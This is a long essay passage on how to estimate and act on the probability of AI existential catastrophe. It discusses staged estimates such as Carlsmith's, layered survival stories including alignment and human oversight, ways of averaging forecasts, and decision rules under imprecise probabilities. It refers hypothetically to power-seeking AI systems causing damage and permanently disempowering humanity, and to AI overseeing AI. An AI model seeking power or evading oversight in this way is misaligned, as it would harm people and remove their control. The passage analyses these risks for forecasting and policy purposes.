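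AGB, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when a claim requires many things to be true, people have to be very confident about something. If a claim requires 22 steps, and each has at most a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the claim's probability is below 10%, so the probabilities of the steps and the claim can't all be between 10% and 90%.

AGB used this to argue that humanity is unlikely to last a billion years. If civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, then 50% for the 20,000 after that, and so on for periods that keep doubling in length, its chance of reaching a billion years is about 0.001%. One respondent answered that human extinction next year also requires billions of people to die, but nobody multiplies their separate chances of dying, since a single disaster could kill them all. Similarly, one very stable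 society could survive all of AGB's periods, so a long list of steps doesn't make an outcome improbable if the steps share a cause.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known staged estimate for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which covers the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems by 2070 and end up permanently disempowered. The paper divides this outcome into steps and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

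| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that looks attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
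| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Five of the six probabilities are moderate and none is below 40%, but their product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Modestly raising the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the original product, and few people could say with confidence which list is better.

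Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and lists several ways it could mislead. His figure is a lower bound in one respect, because a catastrophe doesn't need all six steps. For example, somebody might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But the estimate could also be too high. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such detailed visions of the future are usually wrong.

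### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way, and Soares shares his objection. In 2016 Yudkowsky named it the "multiple-stage fallacy", using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's reasoning he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

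Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or don't change their minds enough when they imagine it.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

A simple model of the nomination shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance at every stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with 40% at every stage. His chance of passing the first stage was

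0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45.5%.

Each success is evidence that he was a strong candidate, so his chance of passing rises over the six stages, from 46% to 51%, 61%, 73%, 83% and 89%. The product is 7.7%, more than eight times the 0.9% (0.455⁶) that comes from using 45.5% at every stage. In the model, his chance of passing the last two stages after four successes is 74%, the same as in the markets.

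Multiplying gives the right result in the model, which also answers the objection. The rule that the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A is a theorem, so a staged estimate can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong or its list of routes is incomplete. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that frozen people will one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier stages, though he agrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

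Still, it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. Another commenter pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that someone's freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that the whole industry had become large and competent, which would improve the odds at nearly every later stage.

### A staged estimate of 2.6%

The same dispute broke out over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and the chance of each if the earlier ones fail:

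- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough: 70%.
- Better alignment methods solve the problem: 70%.
- People see alarming near misses and shut the systems down: 60%.
- The systems can't defeat humanity anyway: 20%.

The probability that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this estimate makes all three mistakes Yudkowsky describes. The blogger had anticipated the objection and said he was explicitly assuming that the earlier stages had failed, but Harms doesn't think saying so is enough.

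The second and third items show why. If ordinary training produces dangerous systems, that is evidence that alignment is hard, and therefore that better methods will fail too. It may also mean that companies or governments have been careless, which makes a shutdown less likely. Suppose the chance that better methods fail should be 60% instead of 30%, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down should be 60% instead of 40%. The estimate then triples to 7.8%. The blogger may have allowed for this already, but he gave better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, so he doesn't seem to have lowered his confidence in them to account for ordinary training having failed.

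Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. A person could misuse an obedient AI, a risk the blogger considers separately and puts at 8%. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most systems were safe. People could also lose power gradually as AIs outcompete them.

Harms's best argument applies the same method to survival. To survive superintelligence for a century, people have to survive it in 2026, in 2027, and in every year after that. Someone who knows little about any particular year might think 99% a reasonable chance of getting through it. Over a hundred years, that gives a 63% probability of doom. A person who refuses to be more than 99% sure of anything can therefore get a low or a high estimate of doom, depending on whether she breaks catastrophe or survival into steps.

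### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide up survival instead of catastrophe. They think people usually dismiss a story of destruction as speculative without noticing that they rely on a story of survival, which may be just as speculative. They describe four such stories:

- Technical plateau: science never gets as far as extremely powerful AI.
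- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The four layers work like slices of Swiss cheese, and a catastrophe happens only if it gets through a hole in every slice. Cappelen and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. They consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as catastrophes.

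| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each layer fails, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues say that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely, which can't be right, since the pessimist already gives survival a 34% chance. They also make a mistake in their example of someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put this person's range for destruction at about 24–81%, but 0.75⁴ is 32%, so it should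 be 32–81%.

They conclude that the risk is at least 5% on any reasonable view. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working. That is a lot of confidence, but the 80% for the plateaus is also an assumption. If she gave them 95%, the total risk would not exceed 5% even if alignment and oversight were certain to fail.

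### How redividing the layers changes the answer

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the multiplication but questions the 50% for each layer. He supposes that someone who knows nothing about the layers applies the principle of indifference to them, and then looks more closely at oversight. People will probably use AI to watch over AI, and that works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. So Grossi divides oversight into a kind that depends on aligned AI and a kind that doesn't, and gives each half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, with a 25% chance. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the probability of destruction becomes

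0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

A third kind of oversight, which depends on a research ban, raises the probability of oversight failure to 83.3% and the probability of destruction to 10.4%.

Grossi calls the first change "roughly a 33% increase", but a rise of 3.125 percentage points from 6.25% is a 50% increase. The 33% may come from dividing the rise by the new figure, 9.375%, instead of the original.

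The 75% has a more serious problem. Before anyone knows whether alignment works, the three cases are oversight that needs aligned AI (25%), oversight that doesn't (25%) and no oversight (50%). If alignment fails, the first case is ruled out, and Grossi adds its 25% to the chance of no oversight. But ruling out a case normally raises the remaining ones in proportion, which would make the chance of oversight one third and the chance of destruction 8.3%. The original 50% also already assumed that alignment had failed, so a person could agree with everything Grossi says about AI overseers and keep the 50%. His example shows how easily an estimate based on indifference changes, but it doesn't establish that the risk is higher than 6.25%.

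Grossi's second example lowers the probability of destruction instead. Because the four stories may not be the only ones, Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a catch-all layer for "other survival stories". Someone indifferent about this layer gives it 50%, which halves the probability of destruction to 3.1%. If she then learns that it contains four separate stories and gives each of them 50%, the probability falls to 0.4%. Nobody can say how many unknown stories there are. Grossi points out that engineers first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony. He concludes that nobody can justify a number or a range for the catch-all layer, and that the same is probably true of catastrophe as a whole.

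Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, more usefully concludes that two methods together give a range for the risk. Listing ways to survive gives an upper bound, because people will miss some and so overestimate the risk. Listing ways to be destroyed, as Carlsmith did, gives a lower bound, because people will miss some of those too and underestimate it. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Dung doesn't think a catch-all layer helps, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. As an example of a neglected way to survive, he describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which none can take over because the others would stop it.

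In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. The friend might stay away for a reason nobody has listed, but illness, a better party and a missing babysitter cover most of the possibilities. The comparison assumes that the listed ways of surviving a superintelligence also cover most of the possibilities, which is the point in dispute. There are no past cases to check that list against, as there are with parties.

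Dung's bounds also depend on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate them. If Carlsmith's 40% for the third step should be 10%, his 5% can't be treated as a lower bound. Bounds on the same event also need the same deadline, but Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the estimate in *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years.

### Two ways to average

Suppose that someone has two models of how AI will develop and finds them equally plausible. One gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it 90%. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is

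0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 45%.

Another method averages the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives their geometric mean. The odds are 1:999 and 9:1, so

√(1/999 × 9) ≈ 0.095, which corresponds to a probability of 0.095/1.095 ≈ 8.7%.

The two answers differ by a factor of five, and only the first is a moderate probability.

She should use the arithmetic mean for her own decision. It weights each model's estimate by her credence in that model, as Ord and colleagues did when they allowed for the possibility that an argument was flawed. If a thousand people were in her position and the first model was right for half of them, about 450 would face a catastrophe, so anyone who planned for 87 would be badly prepared.

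Pooling the forecasts of several people is different. Imagine that one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 90%, and that both then see evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Their probabilities become about 1% and 99%, with an arithmetic mean of 50%. But if somebody had averaged their first forecasts to get 45%, and then updated that number on the same evidence, the result would have been 89%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 49% in either order. This is a good property for a panel whose members keep receiving the same news. (The person with two models doesn't have the problem, because the evidence also makes her trust the second model more. She gets 89% whichever way she does the calculation.)

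With the geometric mean, as with the principle of indifference, the answer depends on how the organisers divide the question. Suppose two forecasters both put AI catastrophe at 41%. One gives 40% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, and the other reverses those figures. Pooling their odds of catastrophe gives 41%, but pooling their odds of each outcome separately gives 7.6% for each, or about 15% in total. The arithmetic mean gives 41% both ways. A single forecaster who answers 0 also brings the geometric mean down to 0.

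So the choice depends on what the numbers represent. An official who consults two experts and believes one of them is right, but doesn't know which, is in the same position as the person with two models and should use 45%. If she thinks both experts are looking at the same evidence and misjudging its strength, the geometric mean of the odds is more sensible, or the median if there are enough experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was a moderate probability but the median wasn't, so whether the field as a whole holds the moderate view depends on which of the two one uses.

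### Whether most possible worlds are safe

In an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, Bates used a related idea to argue that people overestimate the danger. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate probabilities for steps based on Carlsmith's. The usual ways of averaging their answers gave a risk between 10% and 50%. Bates instead kept the full distribution of answers at each step and multiplied the distributions. This gave a best estimate of 1.6% and a better-than-even chance that the true risk was below 3%.

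A product is small if any one of its factors is small, so when people are very unsure about every factor, most combinations give a low risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the probability of each is independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The median risk is 0.07%. The mean is 1.6%, and more than half of it comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step has a probability of 90%.

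This effect is real, but the figures depend on the steps being independent. If a single fact about AI makes all six probabilities 90% or all six 10%, with equal chance, the mean rises to 27%. Such connections seem likely, because if alignment is hard, more deployed systems would seek power and fewer people could stop them. Bates acknowledges that the results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure.

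Critics also object to the idea of a typical risk. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the blogger titotal imagines a woman called Harriet who considers three models. She gives 5% credence to a model in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to one in which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is one in a trillion. Her mean risk is 5.7% and her median is 1%. A commenter on the post argued that such a median makes no sense, because two people with the same beliefs can get different medians by describing those beliefs differently.

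Harriet's case shows this. In her second model, the risk is 1% because people might miss all the warnings. She could split that model into two more detailed ones, one in which people miss all the warnings and die (0.7% credence) and one in which they notice and survive (69.3%). Her beliefs would be unchanged and her mean would still be 5.7%, but her median would fall from 1% to almost 0.

Another commenter defended such figures as rough predictions of what a person would think after learning much more. On this reading, Bates's result means that further research would probably bring the estimate below 3%. Even if it would, that doesn't make 3% the right estimate today. If someone thinks research has a 90% chance of bringing her estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of bringing it to 60%, her estimate now should be 6.9%, the average weighted by those chances, even though she will probably end up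 at 1%.

These objections don't undermine Bates's practical advice. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. Bates suggests starting with the chance that people could stop an AI that already controls substantial resources, because knowing it would best distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones and few people have tried to estimate it.

### The humble cosmologist

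The cosmologist in titotal's title shows what happens when someone takes the arithmetic mean under nearly complete ignorance. A journalist asks him how likely it is that our world is a simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. He says he has no idea, but when she presses him for numbers, he says the probability is probably higher than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He doesn't know its order of magnitude, so he gives 1% credence to each of the hundred orders of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. A few days later he reads in the newspaper that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, which is the arithmetic mean of the distribution he gave.

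The newspaper's arithmetic is correct. If his credence is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the density at a probability *p* is 1/(*p* × ln 10¹⁰⁰). To find the mean, multiply this by *p* and integrate from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. The *p* cancels, which leaves

(1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰)/(100 × ln 10) ≈ 1/230, or 0.43%.

His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his mean is about 0.43%. He gave a credence of 1% to the top band, which runs from 10% to 100% and averages 39%, so that band contributes 0.39 percentage points, or nine tenths of the mean. The other 99 bands together add 0.04 points.

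The blogger finds it troubling that this makes a shutdown look far more dangerous than a large asteroid. Astronomers have evidence about asteroids, from which they estimate the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million this century. The shutdown gets a higher probability only because nobody can rule it out. This reasoning implies that people should worry more about threats that are harder to test.

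Several commenters sided with the journalist, and they seem to be right about the arithmetic. A person who really gives 1% credence to the chance being above 10% can't also think the overall probability is negligible. But the cosmologist probably doesn't hold that credence. He gave the top band 1% because there were a hundred bands, without asking whether a shutdown might really have a 10% chance. If he removed that band and spread his credence over the other 99, his mean would fall to about 1 in 2,280.

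The bottom of his range is just as arbitrary. For any lower limit *a* close to 0, the mean is about −1/ln *a*:

| Lower limit | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.43% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.043% |

One commenter noted that there is no natural place to stop lowering the limit, and that the mean approaches 0 as the limit does. Another pointed out that statisticians who want an uninformative prior for an unknown probability usually choose Beta(0.5, 0.5), the distribution Freitas-Groff used for inventions. Its mean is 50%. This commenter doubted that any such prior suits the cosmologist's question, but had no better answer. The cosmologist could therefore express his ignorance as a probability of 50%, 0.43% or practically 0.

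The same calculation applies to someone who says that the risk from AI could be of any order of magnitude. If she spreads her credence evenly across the orders of magnitude from 1 in 10,000 to 1, her mean is 10.9%, just inside the moderate band. If she then decides that she knows even less, and lowers the limit to 1 in a million, her mean falls to 7.2%, which is below the band.

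## Whether a middling number and a range lead to different decisions

Two people can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe and still agree on what to do about it. The standard way to compare options is by expected utility, which is the value of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability, added together. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it. Someone whose credence in the catastrophe is p expects to lose p × L if she does nothing, so she should take the precaution when

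p × L > C, or in other words p > C/L.

Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units. A precaution that uses up 2 units is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Everyone with a moderate probability should take it, and so should anyone who shares the 5% median of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A precaution that uses up 30 units is worth taking only above 30%, so people with moderate probabilities should make different choices. Someone at 10% expects to lose 10 units by doing nothing, so the precaution would leave them 20 units worse off on average. Someone at 90% expects to lose 90 units, so it would leave them 60 better off.

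Estimates between 10% and 90% can call for different responses. They call for much the same response when a precaution costs little and works well, but then many people with lower estimates should take it too. Few precautions work that well. If a testing law costs 2 units but would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, it saves an average of p × 10 units instead of p × 100, where p is the probability of catastrophe. The law is then worth passing only if p is above 20%, rather than 2%.

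The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% multiplies the expected loss by nine, while counting everyone who might ever live, rather than only people alive today, could multiply it by millions. If the loss were 10,000 units, a precaution that sacrificed 30 units to prevent it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.3%. Even the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, exceeds that.

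A range is enough to decide whether to take a precaution if the threshold lies outside it. If Jan Leike's 10–90% is read as an imprecise credence, every probability in it favours the precaution when the threshold is 2%. When the threshold is 30%, only some of them do, so the range doesn't settle the decision, although a single credence of 50% would.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people treat known and unknown odds differently, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version of his example. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of four bets pays the same prize:

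| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than blue. Bets III and IV both win on yellow, so preferring IV to III implies that blue is more likely than red.

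These people are choosing the bets whose odds they know. They may suspect a trick, since whoever offers a bet on blue might have filled the urn with yellow marbles. Some experiments also suggest that the pattern is rarer than people used to think. But if it is reasonable to prefer known odds, a range can lead to different decisions than a number in the middle of it. An official with this preference might pay more to remove a risk somewhere between 10% and 90% than a known risk of 50%.

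A range alone doesn't produce that preference. Katie Steele argues in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) that sets of probabilities can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but don't explain why somebody would firmly prefer them. To have that preference, a person also needs a rule for choosing when the probabilities in their set disagree.

### Rules for choosing with a range

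Philosophers and economists have proposed many such rules. Here are four, applied to someone whose probability of catastrophe ranges from 10% to 90%. She can restrict AI and lose 30 units, or do nothing and risk losing 100. Her expected loss from doing nothing ranges from 10 to 90.

| Rule | What it recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Any option that is best according to at least one function in the set | Either option is allowed |
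| Best worst case (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) | The option whose worst expected result is least bad | Restrict: 30 is better than 90 |
| Best best case | The option whose best expected result is highest | Do nothing: 10 is better than 30 |
| Weighted mix | The option with the best weighted average of its worst and best expected results | Restrict if the worst case gets a weight above 25% |

For the last rule, let *w* be the weight on the worst case. Doing nothing then scores 90*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 + 80*w* units of loss, which is more than 30 when *w* is above one quarter. The evidence about AI does not determine *w*.

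*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six rules and shows that they can disagree in a simple example. One of them, maximality, rejects an option only if some other option is better according to every function. Suppose the official could also take a half measure that costs 15 units and removes 40% of the risk. At every probability, either full restriction or doing nothing is better than the half measure, so the permissive rule forbids it. But full restriction is worse than the half measure when the probability is below 25%, and doing nothing is worse when it is above 37.5%. Neither is better than the half measure throughout the range, so maximality allows it.

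Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that all these rules give too much weight to one or two functions. The permissive rule allows an option that a single function supports, even if nearly all the others count against it. The worst-case rule and the weighted mix use only the ends of the range, which people are usually least sure about. Someone who narrowed her range from 10–90% to 10–60% would lower her worst case by a third, even if she thought the middle of the range was just as plausible as before.

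When she chooses between restricting AI and doing nothing, she acts like someone with a single number under the rules that give a definite answer. She acts as if the probability were 90% under the worst-case rule, and as if it were 50% under an equal mix. You can tell a range from a single number only by looking at several of her choices together, as with Ellsberg's four bets.

### Elga's two bets

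Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a pair of choices to argue against ranges. Someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the claim between the two offers. Elga thinks it would be irrational to decline both.

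A person with a single credence p never declines both bets. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one bet therefore has a positive expected gain at every value of p. For someone with a range of 10–80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. The permissive rule allows her to decline each bet, and so to decline both. The worst-case rule requires her to decline both if she judges each bet on its own.

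Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose one ministry can fund factories that pay off only if advanced AI is safe, another can fund emergency systems that pay off only if it isn't, and the payoffs match those of Elga's bets. If each ministry judges its own project by the worst case, the government funds neither and gives up the certain gain from funding both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. One is to bet as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth exactly $45. But evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 45% seems too thin to support a price of exactly $45. Another way is to let her choices narrow the range, so that declining A leaves her with 60–80% and makes B attractive. But declining A gives her no evidence about the claim, just as putting on a raincoat gives someone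 no evidence that it will rain.

A more promising reply is to evaluate whole plans, so that she may decline A only as part of a plan to accept B. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has just declined A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Bet B would have the same consequences for her in both, yet a rule about plans requires her to accept B in the first and lets her decline it in the second. The drawback is that her past choices restrict her even when they don't affect what she can now gain. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what sequences of choices must look like. For the two ministries, at least, the drawback seems small, because the government can put both projects in one budget.

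Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule can also get the right answer if the person looks ahead. Suppose she accepts A. When B arrives, she will take it, because holding both guarantees $5, while keeping A alone has a worst expected result of −$5. If she declines A, she will decline B too and get nothing. She can foresee this, so she accepts both.

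But someone who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid information. In the example of the Victorian mayor's dog, suppose a bet on the coin costs $4 and pays $10 for heads. Before the woman sees the label, the bet has an expected gain of $1. Either label would widen her credence to 0–100%, so the worst case would be a loss of $4 and she would decline. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $1 to bet without looking. An official who followed the rule might refuse to look at the results of a safety test for the same reason.

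James Joyce's defence of ranges doesn't depend on finding a good decision rule. In a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, he says that when data are incomplete or equivocal, the right response is often to have opinions that are "similarly incomplete, imprecise or equivocal". On this view, problems with betting don't make the evidence any more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that even if every decision rule failed, we would still need a way to represent suspended judgement. These arguments support using a range to describe belief, but they don't help an official who has to choose.

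Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* extends the indeterminacy to choice. If an act is permissible on only some functions, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. This handles Elga's bets well. Declining both bets is wrong on every function, so it is definitely wrong, though declining either one is not definitely wrong on its own. In the 30% case, however, it is indeterminate both whether she may restrict AI and whether she may do nothing. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, objects that Rinard's rule and two others have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices, which are among the main reasons for wanting a range.

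### The risks of being cautious

Under the worst-case rule, restricting AI was the better choice because it had a fixed loss of 30 units. Suppose instead that restriction could go badly wrong, for example by pushing research into secret military projects, and that its expected loss is anywhere from 30 to 95 units. Its worst case then exceeds the 90 units that could be lost by doing nothing, so doing nothing becomes the better choice under the same rule. People therefore have to decide which option is the cautious one before advice to be cautious is useful.

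Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would raise this to 1,400, the figure for someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

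(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

Everyone with an estimate between 10% and 90% would agree in this case too, this time to go ahead. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and they would disagree again.

This comparison considers only launching now or never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, many of his models favour a delay of months or a few years. He thinks a short pause would help most after developers have a system they can test but before they release it widely. Old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, or a strong enforcement apparatus might make the world more totalitarian. Faster computers could accumulate during the pause and make later progress more sudden, and a temporary pause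 could become permanent.

One argument for caution is that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, while extinction would also prevent every later generation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse that restriction all things considered. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that humanity might rationally accept risks of a few per cent, far below 97%. If that were the limit, everyone with a moderate probability would wait. Extinction, unlike a delay, is also permanent. And a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, whereas a patient consents to her own surgery. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

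Counting only people alive today can also justify caution. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, delaying it by a year would prevent more deaths than it caused if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom's timing models assume a death rate of 2.5% a year, much higher than the current rate, because a constant rate has to be that high to leave people 40 more years to live on average. This makes short delays look over three times as deadly as they would be. In his simplest timing model, if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. With the actual current death rate, it is best to wait until the risk is about 6%. Someone who puts the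 risk at 20% today would wait eight months under the assumed death rate and roughly a decade under the actual one.

These disagreements are about whose lives count, how long a delay would last, and how much safer it would make AI. Replacing "50%" with "10–90%" doesn't help resolve any of them.

### Policies that do well enough in most models

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Planners can look for such policies using robust decision-making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts build a computer model, run each policy through many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. One study of climate policy used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for new technology. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how analysts could use the method to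 plan flood walls, where an early round of simulations might lead them to an arrangement nobody had considered.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a decision rule that often accompanies this method. It recommends the option that gives acceptable results across the widest range of models, even if another option would be best in some of them. In the 30% case, suppose an expected loss of up to 35 units is acceptable. Restriction always means a loss of 30, so it is acceptable throughout the range. Doing nothing is acceptable only if the probability is 35% or less, which is under a third of the range from 10% to 90%. The rule therefore recommends restriction. But if only losses up to 25 units are acceptable, restriction is never acceptable, while doing nothing still is for probabilities up to 25%, so the rule recommends doing nothing. Someone has to choose the limit on acceptable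 losses, and ignorance about AI doesn't determine what it should be.

The rule may also rely on hidden probabilities. To say that an option does well in "under a third of the range", we have to measure parts of the range. Measuring them by width looks a lot like treating every probability from 10% to 90% as equally likely, which gives an overall credence of exactly 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one could reply that if none of the probability functions in the set is the true one, we can measure how many of them favor an option without giving each a chance of being true. But they note that planners often call the probabilities "unknown", as if one of them were correct. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of probability functions, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

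Planners usually call a policy acceptable if it does nearly as well as the best available alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because adding a new option can otherwise change which of the old ones ranks best. A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

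Robust satisficing is attractive for AI because it makes people search for policies that work under several models. But there is little evidence that it leads to better long-term decisions, since nobody has yet observed the long-term results. It also can't make a policy robust to a danger that none of the models includes.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

A moderate probability has a clear advantage in policy arguments because it avoids critics' occasional objection that concern about AI depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If a one in a trillion chance of losing 10²⁰ future lives counts as 100 million expected deaths, almost any far-fetched story could justify almost any expense. Many people reasonably distrust such arguments, even if they can't say exactly what is wrong with them.

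Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% doesn't need an argument like that. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, without counting future people. Nobody thinks it strange to prepare for a 10% chance of disaster. A 1% chance would justify preparing almost as well, since people routinely insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

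The choice of a precaution also depends on how much it would lower the risk. A treaty might lower it from 10% to 8%, but a single donation might lower it by less than one in a billion. A donor who justifies her gift by the vast number of future lives at stake may be relying on a tiny probability that it prevents a catastrophe, even though the risk itself is moderate.

None of this is evidence that the probability is 10%. Catastrophe isn't more likely just because a higher number would make the case for AI safety sound more respectable. Someone who wants to avoid being accused of relying on tiny probabilities has a motive to prefer 10% to one in a million, so she should be especially careful about how she arrived at 10%.
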